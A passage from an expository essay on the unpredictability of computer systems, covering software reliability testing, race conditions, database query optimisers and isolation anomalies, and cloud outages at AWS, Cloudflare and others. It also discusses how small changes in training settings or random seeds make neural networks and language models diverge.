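Dijkstra (1992) gave a short counting argument in *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable* after someone challenged the claim that small changes in a computer can never reliably have small effects. Suppose that changing any one bit in a store of n bits alters the stored value by at most 1. Changing at most n bits turns any pattern into any other, so no two values can differ by more than n. Such a store could hold only the whole numbers from 0 to n, whereas ordinary binary numbers run from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. Keeping the effect of each change small is therefore possible, but it takes exponentially more bits.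 Counting to a million, for example, would take a million bits instead of 20.

The argument shows that some bits must matter a great deal, but most may not. Changing the last bit of a number alters it by 1, and changing a letter in a programmer's comment has no effect on what the program does. In practice, a programmer can infer very little about the size of an edit's effect from the size of the edit.

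### What tests can establish

Because programs lack continuity, testing one input doesn't show that nearby inputs will work. A routine that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10²² years, nearly a trillion times the age of the universe. In 1994, Intel sold Pentium processors that divided some pairs of numbers wrongly because a lookup table lacked a few entries. Intel estimated that the error affected about one in nine billion random divisions. The mathematician Thomas Nicely found it because his calculations with prime numbers didn't agree.

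A user may accept a program that sometimes fails if the failures are rare enough. But it's odd to give software a failure rate, because code doesn't wear out and a deterministic program fails on the same inputs every time. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, attribute the randomness to the program's inputs. These arrive irregularly from the outside world, so the ones that cause failures also arrive at irregular times.

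Suppose a manufacturer wants to show by testing that a flight-control program fails less than once in a billion hours. If failures occur at an average rate of r per hour, the probability of running for T hours without one is e^(−rT). For 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a program failing once in a billion hours would have only a 5% chance of passing. Setting e^(−rT) to 0.05 gives T = ln(20)/r, or about three billion hours (340,000 years) without a failure. Butler and Finelli used a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait 1,141,550 years on average for one copy of such a program to fail, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

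Some engineers hoped to save time by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, then two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers find the same things difficult. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would allow. Voting may still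 help, but nobody can claim a failure rate of three in a trillion without testing for shared failures, which takes as long as testing directly for a low failure rate.

The limit is less severe for slow systems. By Butler and Finelli's figures, if a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure in testing falls to 1.3 years. For more demanding cases, Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". The aviation software standard DO-178C gives no guidance on models that predict reliability from development data because they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

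Butler and Finelli also predicted that major disasters would almost certainly become more frequent unless design methods changed greatly. But commercial aviation's fatal accident rate has fallen substantially since 1993, so software can apparently be very reliable even though no test could have established this beforehand. The worst recent counterexample is the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The software involved did roughly what its designers had specified, which included pushing the nose down based on readings from a single sensor.

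John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, replied to Parnas in *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science prevents even the most complex programs from being verified. He was right that proof can cover inputs that tests never reach. But a proof needs a specification, and Parnas had pointed out that nobody could know before the battle what the enemy's missiles and decoys would look like. Bloch's binary search had a specification and a proof, and it still failed because one assumption about numbers was false on a real machine.

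### The same program at different speeds

A program's running time can be unpredictable even when its output is predictable. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) timed a loop that adds 1 to each of three counters 65,536 times. They changed only the length of an environment variable, a named piece of text, such as a user name, that the operating system passes to every program it starts. The loop never used this variable. The counters always reached the same totals, but the running time often changed by about 33%, and once by almost 300%.

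The operating system loads these variables into memory ahead of some of the program's working data, so a longer variable shifts that data. The processor handles data faster at some positions than at others. When the team fixed the data's starting position, the effect disappeared for all but one of their standard test programs, and they traced that exception to another shift in memory. They couldn't establish exactly which circuits were responsible, partly because Intel doesn't publish full details of its chips.

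These shifts can reverse the result of an experiment. A compiler is software that translates a programmer's text into machine instructions. The team tested whether a compiler produces faster programs on its O3 setting than on the less aggressive O2. For a test program called lbm, O3 appeared to be between 12% slower and 9% faster, depending on the length of the unused variable. The order in which the programmer combined the files of another program, perlbench, made a similar difference. The team then reviewed 88 recent papers that reported experiments on computer systems and found a median improvement of 10%. None of the papers had dealt with the problem satisfactorily.

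Repeated runs with the same setup took nearly the same time, so the differences between setups were not random, and an experimenter could get a precise, reproducible and misleading answer from a single setup. Averages over many setups were more trustworthy. Across 484 combinations of file order and variable length, O3 made perlbench faster by 0.7%, plus or minus 0.3 percentage points.

Some of the same researchers studied a running computer the way a physicist would study a pendulum. Mytkowicz, Bradley and Diwan (2007), in *Experimental evidence of chaotic dynamics in computer hardware*, recorded how many instructions an IBM processor completed per clock cycle while it compressed a file. They found moments when the recent records were nearly the same and measured how quickly the records then diverged. They reported a Lyapunov exponent of 0.179 per billion cycles, a rate at which small differences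 double about every three seconds. On its own, this is weak evidence of chaos, because the steady growth lasted only about a billion cycles. An exponent of that size enlarges a difference by just a fifth in that time, and over so short a stretch exponential growth looks much like other kinds of growth. Other measures of chaos gave consistent results, but the team urged extreme caution in using all of these measures.

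The same three researchers followed this with *Computer systems are dynamical systems* (2009). Their project page, *The Nonlinear Dynamics of Computer Performance*, describes a loop of three instructions whose memory delays were chaotic on one Intel processor and periodic on another. Reordering the instructions lowered the exponent by 25%. Garland, James and Bradley found in *Determinism, Complexity, and Predictability in Computer Performance* (2013) that forecasting rules could predict the processor and memory loads of some simple programs, but not those of complex ones such as the compiler gcc.

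A finite machine with no outside input must eventually repeat a state, so its timing can't be chaotic forever, but "chaotic" can still be a fair description for as long as anyone will run it. The compressor produces the same file every time despite the irregular timing.

### Two threads and one counter

Timing can change the result when parts of a program share data. A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others in the same program. Suppose a website counts its visitors, the counter stands at 100, and two threads each record a new visitor. Each thread reads the counter, adds 1 to its own copy and writes the sum back. The counter should end at 102. But the processor may let both threads read 100 before either writes. Both then write 101, so the counter misses one visitor even though each thread did exactly what the programmer wrote.

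This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order of events that the program doesn't control. Choosing which three of the six steps belong to A determines the order, so there are C(6, 3) = 20 possible orders. The total is correct only if one thread writes before the other reads, which means that one must finish before the other begins. Only 2 of the orders do this, and the other 18 give a wrong total. Two threads of ten steps each have 184,756 possible orders, and two threads of a hundred steps each have about 9 × 10⁵⁸.

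Some orders are less likely than others, which makes the fault harder to find. The three steps may take a few billionths of a second, and visitors usually arrive much further apart, so the counter may be right in every test. R&D World reports that the distance between a computer's parts, or even the temperature of its wires, can change the order in which information arrives and cause errors in tasks that had run smoothly hundreds of times. Adding a line to record what the threads are doing may alter the timing enough to make the fault disappear.

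Parnas wrote that thinking through such a program in the order the computer will execute it "results in systems that nobody can understand completely". In one of his examples, an unlucky sequence of events kept a space shuttle flight on the ground. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had a more serious fault of this kind. On two occasions in 1986, an operator at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, corrected a treatment setting within the eight seconds that the machine took to set its magnets. Part of the program never registered the change, and both patients received fatal overdoses. Hospital staff could reproduce the fault only after practising until they could type quickly enough. The earlier Therac-20 contained the same software error but caused no known injuries, because separate safety circuits stopped the beam.

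Programmers prevent the lost visitor with a lock, which lets only one thread at a time carry out the three steps. Of the 20 orders, only the two correct ones remain. Nobody can predict which of the two will occur, but it doesn't matter because both give the right count. However, if two threads each hold a lock that the other needs, both will wait forever.

### Programs that nobody understands

A programmer who can't trace a fault to its cause may add a rule to get round it. As such patches pile up, according to Minsky's *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas* (1967), the programmer loses track of the details, can no longer predict what the program will do, and "begins to hope instead of know". Minsky, a founder of AI research, said this was already true of some big programs and would soon get worse as several people worked on the same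 one. He saw this as the real flaw in the saying that a computer does only what its programmer told it to do, because "There isn't any one programmer."

Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the early chatbot ELIZA, found this much more alarming. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) described Mathlab, a large program for algebra and calculus that rested on explicit theory. Unless the program contained an error, a user who rejected one of its results had to be disagreeing with a particular piece of mathematics. He wrote that many other large programs used by governments and armies had no such theory behind them and were "enormous patchworks of programming techniques". His examples included the systems that selected targets in Vietnam.

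Weizenbaum developed the argument in "Incomprehensible Programs", a chapter of his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Teams build the largest systems over many years, and most of the original programmers have left by the time anyone uses them. By then, nobody knows the rules behind the decisions the system makes or guides. Nobody dares to change much, because a substantial change may break the whole system beyond repair, so it can only grow. A University of St Andrews lecture illustrates his point with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone may know how Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move.

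He overstated how hard such systems are to change. Before 2000, organisations around the world searched decades-old programs for two-digit years, which would have made 2000 look like 1900. Many of the original programmers had retired or died, but people could still learn enough from the text of the programs to make repairs that largely worked. The repairs cost hundreds of billions of dollars by most estimates, and they required people to understand only how the programs handled dates.

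Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, accepted that large programs had become too complicated to specify fully in advance. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) wrote that the secret of the brain is that "it is grown, not built", and he recommended growing software the same way. He advised programmers to first get a system running that does almost nothing, with dummies in place of most of its parts, and then replace the dummies one by one. If the system stops working, the latest addition is the most likely cause.

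Amodei borrowed nearly the same phrase from Olah to set AI apart from ordinary software, but Brooks used it as advice to programmers. In the programs Brooks had in mind, people still wrote every part and could say what it was for. Even so, the contrast between grown AI and built software is less sharp than the phrase suggests.

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that a program's text and documentation never contain everything its programmers know about it. In one of his cases, a team extending another team's compiler had the full text, thorough documentation and the original team's advice, but still proposed patches that would have ruined the design. The original team saw at once how to make the same changes simply. Naur called the programmers' understanding the program's "theory", and considered a program dead once the people who have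 that understanding disperse, even if it still runs.

### Code that AI wrote

When a language model writes the code, perhaps nobody has ever held the theory. In January 2026 Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, published a survey of more than 1,100 developers. It found that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project.

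Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin measured understanding directly in a randomised experiment at Anthropic, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar Python library for handling several activities at once. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding faults. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, too little to distinguish from chance. Programmers who handed it the whole task tended to score below 40%, while those who asked for explanations, or asked about the concepts and wrote the code themselves, did much better. But these groups were small, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones may have scored higher anyway.

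The experiment tested what people learned about an unfamiliar tool in about an hour, not how well a team understands a large program that AI agents have written over months. A study by Yunhan Qiao and colleagues, *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming* (2025), came a little closer to that situation. In it, 18 graduate students added features to an existing program, both with and without the assistant GitHub Copilot. With Copilot, they worked faster and their code passed more tests, but they understood the existing program no better and no worse. The students who understood it best did not pass noticeably more tests, though a group of 18 is too small to rule out a modest connection.

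## How do databases and other large systems become unpredictable?

A database stores tables, such as one of customers and one of orders, and users query it in languages such as SQL. A query describes the wanted rows, for instance all unpaid orders from customers in Paris, but not how to find them. Software in the database, called the query optimiser, chooses the method, or plan. Users usually don't see this plan, whereas programmers who extend an existing program can read its text. Every correct plan returns the same rows, but one may take a second and another an hour.

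### How small errors multiply

There are about 17.6 billion ways to combine ten tables two at a time, and the work required often varies by orders of magnitude depending on the order (Leis, Radke and colleagues, 2017, *Cardinality Estimation Done Right*). A database's optimiser can't time them all, so it estimates how many rows each step would produce and picks the plan with the least estimated work. It bases these estimates on stored summaries of each column, such as how many different values it has and how many rows fall in each range. Nearly all databases fill the gaps with strong assumptions, mainly that values are spread evenly and that columns are independent.

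Suppose a shop has a million customers. One in 50 lives in Paris, and one in 20 has chosen French as their language. The optimiser treats these facts as independent, so it estimates that one customer in 1,000 fits both descriptions, or 1,000 customers in all. But nearly everyone in Paris has chosen French, so the true number is about 20,000. The next step joins these customers to their orders. The average customer has placed five orders and the average Parisian ten, so the estimate is 5,000 orders and the true number is 200,000. The query then keeps only orders sent by bicycle courier, which make up one in ten overall but half of those in Paris. The estimate is now 500 rows, and the true number is 100,000. The errors at the three steps, by factors of 20, 2 and 5, multiply to a factor of 200.

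The database still has to find the payment for each order. It can look up payments one at a time, at 5 milliseconds each, or read the whole payments table in 20 seconds. The optimiser picks the lookups because they would take 2.5 seconds for 500 rows, but they take more than eight minutes for 100,000 rows.

Leis, Gubichev and colleagues measured such errors in *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?* (2015). They tested PostgreSQL, HyPer (a research database) and three unnamed commercial products on real data about films. All five routinely produced large errors. In PostgreSQL, 16% of the estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more after one join, 32% after two and 52% after three. The team's later article, *Query Optimization Through the Looking Glass*, describes the film data as "riddled with correlations". These correlations make the test hard, but it is still fair because most real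 data have them too.

Bad estimates don't always lead to bad plans. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Re-optimization* (2019) reports that modern optimisers usually choose plans close to the best available, but that a few queries run about ten times slower than they could. It proposes comparing the estimated number of rows with the actual number and choosing a new plan if they differ too much. A simple version of this method made the 20 slowest queries on the film data 27% faster, which is most of the improvement that perfect estimates would have achieved.

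An optimiser's choices can be hard to predict even when its estimates are sound. Reddy and Haritsa mapped these choices in *Analyzing Plan Diagrams of Database Query Optimizers* (2005). They varied how many rows matched each of two conditions in a query, recorded which plan a commercial optimiser chose at each point, and gave each plan its own colour. For the shop's payments, a one-dimensional map would have two colours, with a boundary at 4,000 rows, where lookups and a full read both take 20 seconds. Many of the real maps resembled "cubist paintings", with intricate patches and irregular borders. In places, the estimated cost fell as the result grew. Messy data can't be the main explanation, because the queries came from TPC-H, a standard benchmark whose artificial data largely fit the usual assumptions.

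Many of the patches make little difference to performance. Reddy and Haritsa found that a less efficient plan could often replace the optimiser's choice with little effect on quality, and *On the Production of Anorexic Plan Diagrams* (2007) showed that maps with many plans can often be reduced to far fewer. Predicting the exact plan may therefore be much harder than predicting roughly how long the query will take.

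PostgreSQL refreshes its table statistics from a random sample of rows, so a row estimate near the threshold for switching query plans can cross it overnight. A query that took two seconds on Monday may then take eight minutes on Tuesday, although nobody has changed the query or the program. An administrator can usually find out why, because PostgreSQL can print the plan with the estimated and actual number of rows at every step.

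### Two doctors on call

A slow query still returns the right rows, but wrong results can appear when several people change the data at once. Databases group the steps of a change into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. For example, a transfer between two bank accounts can't take money out of the first without adding it to the second.

Suppose a hospital requires at least one doctor to be on call. Dr Ahmed and Dr Brown are both on call, and both press the button to sign off at the same moment. Each press starts a transaction that counts the doctors on call and, if there are at least two, marks the doctor who pressed the button as off duty. Many databases give each transaction a snapshot of the data as it stood when the transaction began, so both transactions count two doctors. The database then checks whether they changed the same row. One changed only Ahmed's row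 and the other only Brown's, so the database accepts both, leaving nobody on call even though each transaction followed the rule.

Database researchers call this write skew. Each transaction relies on a row that the other one changes. A check for conflicting writes would catch the similar race condition in which a website's counter misses a visitor, because both threads write to the same counter. It would miss write skew because the transactions write to different rows.

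Databases offer several isolation levels, which determine how far simultaneous transactions can affect one another. The strictest, serialisable, requires the result to be the same as if the transactions had run one at a time in some order. If Ahmed's had run first, Brown's would have counted one doctor and stopped, so this level rules out an empty rota. The SQL standard defines the weaker levels by the anomalies they forbid. At "read committed", a transaction never reads another's unfinished changes. At "repeatable read", a row that a transaction reads twice is also the same both times. In 1995 Hal Berenson and colleagues pointed out that snapshots prevent every anomaly on the standard's list but still allow write skew.

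Strict isolation slows a database because some transactions must wait or start again. Many databases use a weaker level by default, such as read committed in PostgreSQL. The names of the levels can also mislead. Oracle's "serializable" level provides only snapshot isolation, so both doctors could sign off under it.

Jepsen, a testing project run by the software engineer Kyle Kingsbury, checks whether databases meet these guarantees. It sends many simultaneous transactions to a database, often while cutting network connections or stopping machines, and records every reply. A program then looks for combinations of replies that the guaranteed isolation level doesn't allow. In 2020 Jepsen found that MongoDB failed to provide snapshot isolation even at its strongest settings. The same year, it found that PostgreSQL's serialisable level could allow the same kind of anomaly as in the doctors' case,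 because of a bug that nobody had noticed for years. In 2025 it found that some PostgreSQL clusters that Amazon runs for its customers could show two readers the same two changes in opposite orders.

Even if a database works as documented, the programmer still has to choose an isolation level that protects the hospital's rule, and one person testing the sign-off button by themselves will never see it fail.

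### When retries keep a system down

Heavy demand can make a system fail even if every transaction is correct. Suppose a database can handle 1,000 requests a second and its users send 600. If a user's app gets no answer within a second, it resends the request up to three times. Answers normally take a few milliseconds, so the apps don't need to resend anything.

One day the database stops for half a second, and 300 requests pile up. None of them waits as long as a second. The database can handle 400 more requests a second than the users send, so it clears the backlog in three quarters of a second.

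If the database stops for ten seconds instead, the requests time out and each one turns into four. The load climbs to 4 × 600 = 2,400 requests a second, and about 20,000 are waiting by the time the database starts again. It then works normally, at its full speed of 1,000 requests a second, but it answers each one after the app has timed out and sent another. Requests therefore keep arriving at 2,400 a second, the queue keeps growing, and no user gets an answer in time. Without retries, the same stop would have left 6,000 requests in the queue, and the database would have cleared them in 15 seconds.

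Nathan Bronson and colleagues called this a metastable failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). The original trigger is gone, but a feedback loop keeps the system down. In this example, the database recovers on its own only if users send fewer than 250 new requests a second, since 4 × 250 is its capacity of 1,000. At 600 a second, it can stay healthy or stay stuck, depending on its recent history.

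This calculation is not chaotic. Anyone who knew the length of the queue could forecast what happens next, but nobody knows in advance when something will stop the database for ten seconds. The operators could buy enough machines to handle 2,400 requests a second, four times the normal demand, but limiting retries to 10% of new requests is cheaper. That limit keeps the load at or below 660 requests a second and lets the database recover from a stop of any length, even if nobody predicted the stop or knows its cause.

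In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Lexiang Huang and colleagues identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations from public incident reports. They attributed at least four of Amazon Web Services' 15 major outages over a decade to such failures.

### Amazon's empty address record

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, suffered another on 20 October 2025, as part of a failure that began the night before in its database service DynamoDB. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to DNS, the internet's directory, which computers use to look up the numerical address for a name.

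One program, the Planner, regularly made new lists of addresses for DynamoDB in Northern Virginia. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently wrote these lists to the directory. Amazon used three so that the others could carry on if one failed. Before starting to apply a list, each Enactor checked once that the list was newer than the last one applied.

That night, one Enactor was unusually delayed. While it was still working through an old list, a second Enactor applied a much newer one and started a clean-up that deletes lists many generations out of date. At about the same time, the slow Enactor wrote its old list over the new one, relying on a check that had been correct at the time but was now out of date. The clean-up then deleted the old list, which was now in use. This left DynamoDB's main regional address with an empty record and the system in an inconsistent state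 that no Enactor could repair.

The doctors' problem is similar. Each Enactor updated the directory in a proper transaction, so two simultaneous updates couldn't mix two lists. But each Enactor made its check before its transaction, and nothing ensured that the result still held when it wrote.

New connections to DynamoDB in the region began to fail at 11:48 pm Pacific time. Engineers identified the directory as the source by 12:38 am and restored its records by 2:25 am. Customers could connect again by 2:40 am, but other services stayed down. EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual computers, uses a manager program that must check each physical server every few minutes to keep a lease on it. These checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for two and a half hours. When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out before finishing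 and had to be queued again.

AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 am engineers began to limit incoming work and restart some of the manager's machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 am, but the next program in line then had a backlog of network settings to send out. Some new virtual computers started without working connections, which caused an automatic health check to take healthy equipment out of service. Most services did not return to normal until 2:20 pm. The outage also disrupted Amazon's video and music streaming and made the messaging app Signal unavailable for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

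### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between many websites and their visitors. On 18 November 2025, a change meant to make one of its databases safer stopped much of that traffic. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

Part of the network uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. A file lists the traits the model should consider. Every five minutes, a database query produced a new version of this file by listing the columns of a table. The query didn't specify which database the table was in. This had never mattered, because the account that ran the query had access to the table's details in only one database.

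At 11:05 UTC, engineers began to give accounts a view of the underlying tables in a second database. The query now returned many columns twice, so the file grew. The software that read the file had reserved memory for at most 200 traits, well above the roughly 60 in use, but the new file exceeded that limit and the software crashed. (Cloudflare also says the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120 traits, so its figures aren't quite consistent.) Parnas's point about discontinuity applies here, since a file with 200 traits would have worked.

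The engineers were updating permissions on the database's machines one at a time. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on a machine that already had the new permissions, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Faults in a company's own software rarely look like this, so the engineers first suspected an attack. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, went down by coincidence.

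Customers on an older version of the software saw no errors, but that version gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites with rules to block bots turned away large numbers of real people.

Engineers stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and had most traffic flowing by 14:30. A backlog of logins, combined with retries, then slowed the customer control panel until they added capacity. All services were normal at 17:06. The fault came from the combination of the query, the limit and the permissions, which people had written and which each made sense on their own. Although the file belonged to a machine learning model, the model's weights did not contribute to the fault.

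### The outages of November 2026

A year later, outages affected Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott, United Airlines and the NSA within a week, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused any of them.

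Microsoft's email service failed on 12 November. A July code change had introduced a fault that made processes inside a server compete for the same lock. Tests missed it because they ran on servers with fewer processor cores, where there is less competition for the lock, according to a Microsoft executive's explanation recounted in Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026). The failure came when nearly 14% of the servers were out of service, which left each of the others with about 16% more work. Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meeting and chat service, had also moved onto the same servers, and American demand was at its daily peak. Microsoft (2026) wrote in its final report that this combination was within normal operating limits and would have been harmless without the fault.

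As servers failed, their traffic moved to the remaining ones and overloaded those as well, until more than 80% were unresponsive. Infoblox, measuring from outside, found that within an hour responses were about 73% below expected levels, while retries pushed connection attempts to as much as 68% above them. Servers that came back were immediately overwhelmed again. Traffic started to recover only after nearly 18 hours.

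On 13 November, radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights in the United States, and the FAA stopped departures nationwide. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, blamed a bad installation, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). A technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, had forced through the installation of a new router on a flawed fibre optic line, which set off a flood of messages that overwhelmed the network. The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent switch from copper to fibre had made worse, according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). Both accounts may be partly right, but one technician's decision is probably not the whole explanation, because a router installed in Texas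 a few weeks earlier had also misbehaved.

Much less is known about the other failures. JPMorgan Chase cited a software bug, and Apple cited an internal update. The NSA said its network went down during scheduled maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed that failure to urgent repairs of security holes in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had helped to find those holes, so it may have contributed indirectly. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

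### How quickly engineers found the causes

The organisations differed widely in how soon they explained what had gone wrong:

| Failure | Time until service returned | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, October 2025 | 3 hours for DynamoDB, 14½ for most other services | Detailed report within four days |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 3 hours for most traffic, 6 for everything | Detailed report the same day |
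| Microsoft, November 2026 | 18 to 24 hours, depending on the measure | Preliminary report after three days, final report after eight |
| FAA, November 2026 | Nearly 5 hours | Two differing accounts after 17 and 18 days |
| JPMorgan Chase, Apple and NSA, November 2026 | Varied | Only brief statements by the end of the month |

The dates of Microsoft's two reports come from 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

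Nobody predicted these failures, but engineers at Amazon, Cloudflare and Microsoft could afterwards identify the faulty part and explain how it led to the outage. They had the source code, records of what the machines had done, and colleagues who knew what each part was for. Once they understood the failures, they also knew what to change. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition, and Cloudflare decided to check its own files as strictly as it checks its customers' files. Amodei complains that the makers of AI models can't explain a model's mistakes in this way.

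The published accounts have limits too. The companies wrote them about their own failures, and outsiders can check only parts of them, as Infoblox did with Microsoft's traffic. Even AWS's detailed report, which traces the outage to one slow Enactor, doesn't explain why it was slow.

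## How sensitive are neural networks to small changes?

A small change can have a large effect in a neural network, as it did at Cloudflare, where a file with too many entries stopped much of the company's traffic. Nearly everything inside a network is continuous, so a slightly different input gives slightly different totals in every layer. But training repeats one calculation thousands or millions of times, and a chatbot repeats another for every word it writes, so a small difference has many chances to grow.

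### Training as a repeated formula

The basic training step is

new weights = old weights − η × slope.

The slope is how fast the error rises as each weight increases. The learning rate, η, is a small number that the developer chooses. If the developer also fixes the order of the examples, the weights at one step determine the weights at the next. Training is then a deterministic system whose state is the list of weights, plus any running averages that the software keeps.

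Suppose a network has a single weight w and an error of 2w². The slope is 4w, so each training step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − 4η. With η = 0.1, w shrinks by 40% a step and training succeeds. With η = 0.4, each step multiplies w by −0.6, so w overshoots zero but still gets closer to it. With η = 0.6, the factor is −1.4 and the error grows without limit. The border between success and failure is a single point, η = 0.5.

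In a real network, the steepness of the error surface changes as the weights move. After a step overshoots, training may recover if the surface is flatter there, or blow up if it is steeper. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, trained tiny networks with 272 weights in two layers, gave each layer its own learning rate, and mapped the border between the pairs of rates for which training converged and those for which it blew up. Zooming in on the border about 50 times, by a factor of two each time, kept revealing new detail across more than ten orders of magnitude. Near such a border, a change in the tenth decimal place of a learning rate can determine whether training works.

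A border like this is a fractal. A smooth curve has dimension 1 and a filled area has dimension 2. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) reports dimensions from 1.17 to 1.98 for Sohl-Dickstein's borders, and also finds fractal-like borders for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Most learning rates are far from the border, and Sohl-Dickstein picked the regions to magnify by hand, but the best settings tend to lie close to it. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) produced fractal borders without a neural network, by adding a cosine ripple to simple error functions, some with only one variable.

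### Different networks, equal scores

Even when training succeeds, a tiny change can lead to a different network. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. They copied a network, altered the copy slightly, and trained both on the same examples in the same order. At the start of training, altering a single weight was enough to make the two networks reach different solutions.

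To check that the difference was real, they mixed the two finished sets of weights in various proportions. If both networks had settled in the same valley of the error surface, the mixtures would have worked about as well as the originals, but they did much worse. Two networks can also have different weights just because their units are in a different order, but matching up the units first didn't help.

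The sensitivity fades quickly. The same alterations had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, the copies ended up in different valleys only if the alteration was about a tenth as large as the initial weights. Raising the learning rate more slowly at the start or using a wider, shallower network reduced the early sensitivity, but the team couldn't eliminate it.

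Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen found in 2021 that changing one initial weight by about a ten-billionth can matter as much as starting from new random weights. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, replicated their result but found that it depended on how long training lasted. Jordan also trained 60,000 CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines all the random choices. The networks averaged 94.42% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best was 1.4 points more accurate than the worst.

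Even that gap was mostly luck. Jordan split the test pictures into two halves, and the networks that scored in the top quarter on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. The networks' mistakes were also nearly independent of each other. For example, 36.2% of the networks recognised one hard picture and 60.7% recognised another. If the mistakes were fully independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, would recognise both, and 21.83% did. Before training, one could therefore forecast a network's overall accuracy to within a fraction of a point, but not whether it would recognise either picture.

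Language models show the same pattern. A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the word that came next, so better guesses mean a lower loss. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) trained a model with 50 million weights five times, using a different seed each time, and the losses had a standard deviation of 0.0027. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on three different samples of text. The losses were all close to 3, with standard deviations between 0.0002 and 0.0032 depending on the settings. The main exceptions come at high learning rates, where *Straight to Zero* (2025) found that the loss sometimes spikes during training and doesn't fully recover.

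Models with the same score still give different answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 small language models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes. Accuracy on standard tests was consistent across seeds, apart from two runs of the largest size whose loss had spiked. But agreement on individual answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On questions with four equally common answers, a score of 0.5 means two models choose the same answer about 62% of the time.

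Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed some of these models through training. At first they all learned how common each word is, and their predictions became more alike. Then they began to use context, and their predictions diverged while every model continued to improve. The predictions of the larger models slowly became more alike again, but those of the smallest never did. Disagreement was greatest on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. The largest model had 410 million weights, so it's uncertain how far today's much larger models would agree.

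### From layer to layer

A finished network can also magnify small differences between inputs. In 2016 Ben Poole, Samuel Schoenholz and their colleagues worked out how this happens in very wide networks with random weights. Suppose each layer has N units, the weights have an average of zero and a variance of σ²/N, and every unit puts its total through an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. When two slightly different inputs pass through a layer, the squared difference between them grows on average by the factor

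χ = σ² × (average squared slope of the curve).

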